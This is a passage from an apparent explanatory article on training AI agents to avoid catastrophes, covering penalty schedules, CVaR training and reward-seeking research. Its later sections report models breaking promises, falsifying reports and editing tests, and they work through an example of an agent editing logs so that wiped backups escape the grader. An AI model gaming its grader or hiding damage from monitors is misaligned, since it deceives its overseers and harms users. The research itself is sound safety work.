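| 5 | 6.0 | Careful | 0.1% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 5.6 | Careful | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 5.2 | Bold | 2% | 6.7 |

The multiplier rises past 5.3, the break-even penalty between the two, and then keeps moving back and forth across it. In the long run, the learner follows Bold in about 21% of rounds and the average catastrophe rate is exactly 0.5%, the same mixture that scored best under the cap. Nobody has to guess the penalty in advance, and it starts low, as Knox and colleagues recommend for a car that can't drive well yet.

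The guarantee applies only to the average, though. A developer who stopped after the seventh round would release Bold, which exceeds the limit fourfold. Real learners change more gradually, and a smaller step size reduces the swings, but the developer still needs to test the final agent itself.

Rare catastrophes also make the multiplier erratic. With a limit of one in 10,000 and 1,000 runs per round, most rounds contain no catastrophe, and the multiplier falls by 0.01. A single catastrophe gives a measured rate of 0.1%, ten times the limit, and raises the multiplier by 0.09. One unlucky round can therefore increase the penalty on an agent that is well within the limit, and several lucky rounds can reduce the penalty on a dangerous one. Training on hazardous tasks helps for the same reason that testing on them makes a rate easier to estimate.

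Researchers have developed these methods mostly on simulated robots. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, a robot earns reward for tasks such as reaching a target and incurs a separate cost for running into hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a unified benchmark for such methods, and *CRAX* (2026) aims to make such benchmarking faster. Results on these tasks have to include both reward and cost, because a robot that stands still can avoid any cost without completing the task.

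A robot in Safety Gym can enter a hazard, carry on and do it again in the same run, so the learner sees many minor mistakes. Success there would be good evidence that a method can balance reward against frequent, minor mistakes. An agent would have far fewer examples of a mistake like deleting the only copy of a database, and a method tuned on Safety Gym might not teach it to avoid one.

### Training on the worst runs

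Another way to discourage disasters is to train on CVaR, the average over the worst runs, instead of the average over all of them. In a batch of $N$ runs, the usual update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q}(R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of run $\tau_i$, $\hat q$ is the reward that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest, and $\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)$ is the direction of weight change that would make run $i$ more likely. The sum leaves out runs better than $\hat q$, so with $\alpha = 5\%$ the learner discards the best 95% of its runs and learns very little about how to succeed.

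It can also stop learning. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes but still fails harmlessly in 20% of its runs. In a batch of 100, the worst five runs are then almost certainly all harmless failures with a reward of 0. The edge $\hat q$ is also 0, so every term in the sum is 0 and the weights don't change, even though about 80 runs in the batch succeeded.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and prove that the chance of escaping it falls exponentially as the share of equally bad runs grows beyond $\alpha$. In the example, the agent learns from a batch only if the batch contains four or fewer failures. That happens in about one batch in 42 at a failure rate of 10%, and in about one in 270,000 at 20%.

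CVaR, the average score over the worst runs, has the same weakness as a ranking rule, since it can stay unchanged when the success rate rises a lot. An agent that learns early to do nothing has no bad runs to improve on, so it may never learn to do anything else.

The remedies make use of the discarded runs. A developer can start with a large $\alpha$, so that successes count at first, and shrink it as the agent improves. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second term, based on all the runs, to the update. The method learned substantially faster than plain CVaR training and consistently beat other existing methods in test environments where researchers can verify cautious behaviour.

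*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) observes that an agent often needs to be careful in only a few places. Its policy combines a part that maximises the average reward, which can learn from every run, with an adjustable part that can add caution near danger. In modified versions of a maze, a lunar-landing game and simulated robots, this method produced cautious policies where other methods failed to learn anything reasonable.

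The idea suits office agents fairly well, since most of their actions are harmless and only a few are dangerous. But these were small control problems in which the risky region was easy to identify. A language model would first have to recognise which commands are dangerous.

### Learning to please the grader

The agent described so far learns from the reward without any notion of where it comes from. A capable language model can also learn to work out what its grader checks and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model aiming for a high grade behaves the same as one aiming to do what its developers intend.

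Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behavior depends more on what it believes its grader rewards or on what it believes OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so any difference in the copies' behavior on the same task must come from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership. The direction of the difference shows which belief has more influence.

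Researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can't complete its programming task without it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise: grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise: grader rewards honesty |
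|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. After seeing the documents about a grader that rewards completion, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it saw any documents. The other set had a larger effect, making a model that usually broke its promise keep it. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

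Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of o3 on 14 programming evaluations, using harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The influence of the other three relative to one another changed much less. The trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely.

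Training that rewards cheating makes models shift their coding style further towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. The average shift in that version was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

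All the evidence about how reward-seeking develops over training comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the measurement became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. The failure is a reason not to assume that every reward produces reward-seeking in every model, but it doesn't refute the o3 result.

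Researchers now study why some tendencies spread in training and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, hypothesizing that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

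Varied tasks prevent an agent from scoring well through one habit, such as always expecting a flat tyre. But if the hypothesis is right, they may also favour an agent that generally works out what the grader rewards. An agent that really cares about avoiding catastrophes can also do well across many environments, so more variety wouldn't necessarily favour the wrong strategy. A toy model can't settle which strategy agents would learn in practice.

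### Avoiding harm or avoiding detection

A training process can penalise only the catastrophes that its grader detects. As an invented example, suppose an agent has three ways of working. The safe way succeeds in 80% of runs and never does damage. A shortcut succeeds in 90% of runs and wipes the backups in 2%. The third way is the same shortcut, except that the agent also edits the log so that the grader detects only one in 20 of the wiped backups.

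With a penalty of 50 per detected catastrophe, the safe way scores 0.80, the open shortcut −0.10 and the quiet shortcut 0.85. The penalty discourages the open shortcut but makes the quiet one the highest-scoring choice. The safe way beats the open shortcut once the penalty exceeds 5, but it beats the quiet one only when the penalty exceeds 100. If the agent finds a way to hide every catastrophe, no penalty will make the safe way score higher.

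In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe how developers who penalise the cheating that an automated monitor catches can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore be useless later.

An alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged runs instead of penalising them, but confines that learning to an add-on set of weights, which the developers remove after training. The researchers hope that the habit of cheating will form in the add-on and be removed with it. In their experiments, removing the add-on could prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The researchers used small models and simple monitors, and they studied cheating rather than destructive accidents.

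The problem may be milder for catastrophes. An agent that wipes a backup by mistake gains nothing from the damage, and learning to check first may be easier than learning to hide the damage. Concealment is more of a worry when the destructive action helps the agent finish, such as when deleting somebody's archive frees disk space for the task. The experiments with o3 didn't test either possibility, because they measured broken promises and falsified reports and didn't include training with a penalty for damage.

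A developer could use a second detector, which plays no part in training, to test whether an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes or only to avoid being penalized for them. For example, the reward could depend on a check of the final state of the files, while a separate program looks for catastrophes in a log of every command. If the catastrophe rate falls from 2% to 0.1% by both measures, the agent has probably learned to avoid the damage. If it falls to 0.1% by the file check but only to 1.5% by the command log, the agent has mostly learned to leave the files looking right.

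The method of Højmark and colleagues offers another check. Two copies of the trained agent would learn from documents that users want their files left intact. One copy would also learn that the grader checks for damaged files, and the other that the grader checks only whether the task is finished. An agent that avoids harm for the users' sake should be equally careful in both cases. If the second copy wipes more backups, the agent's caution depended at least partly on the grader, and a low catastrophe rate in a test it recognises would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.
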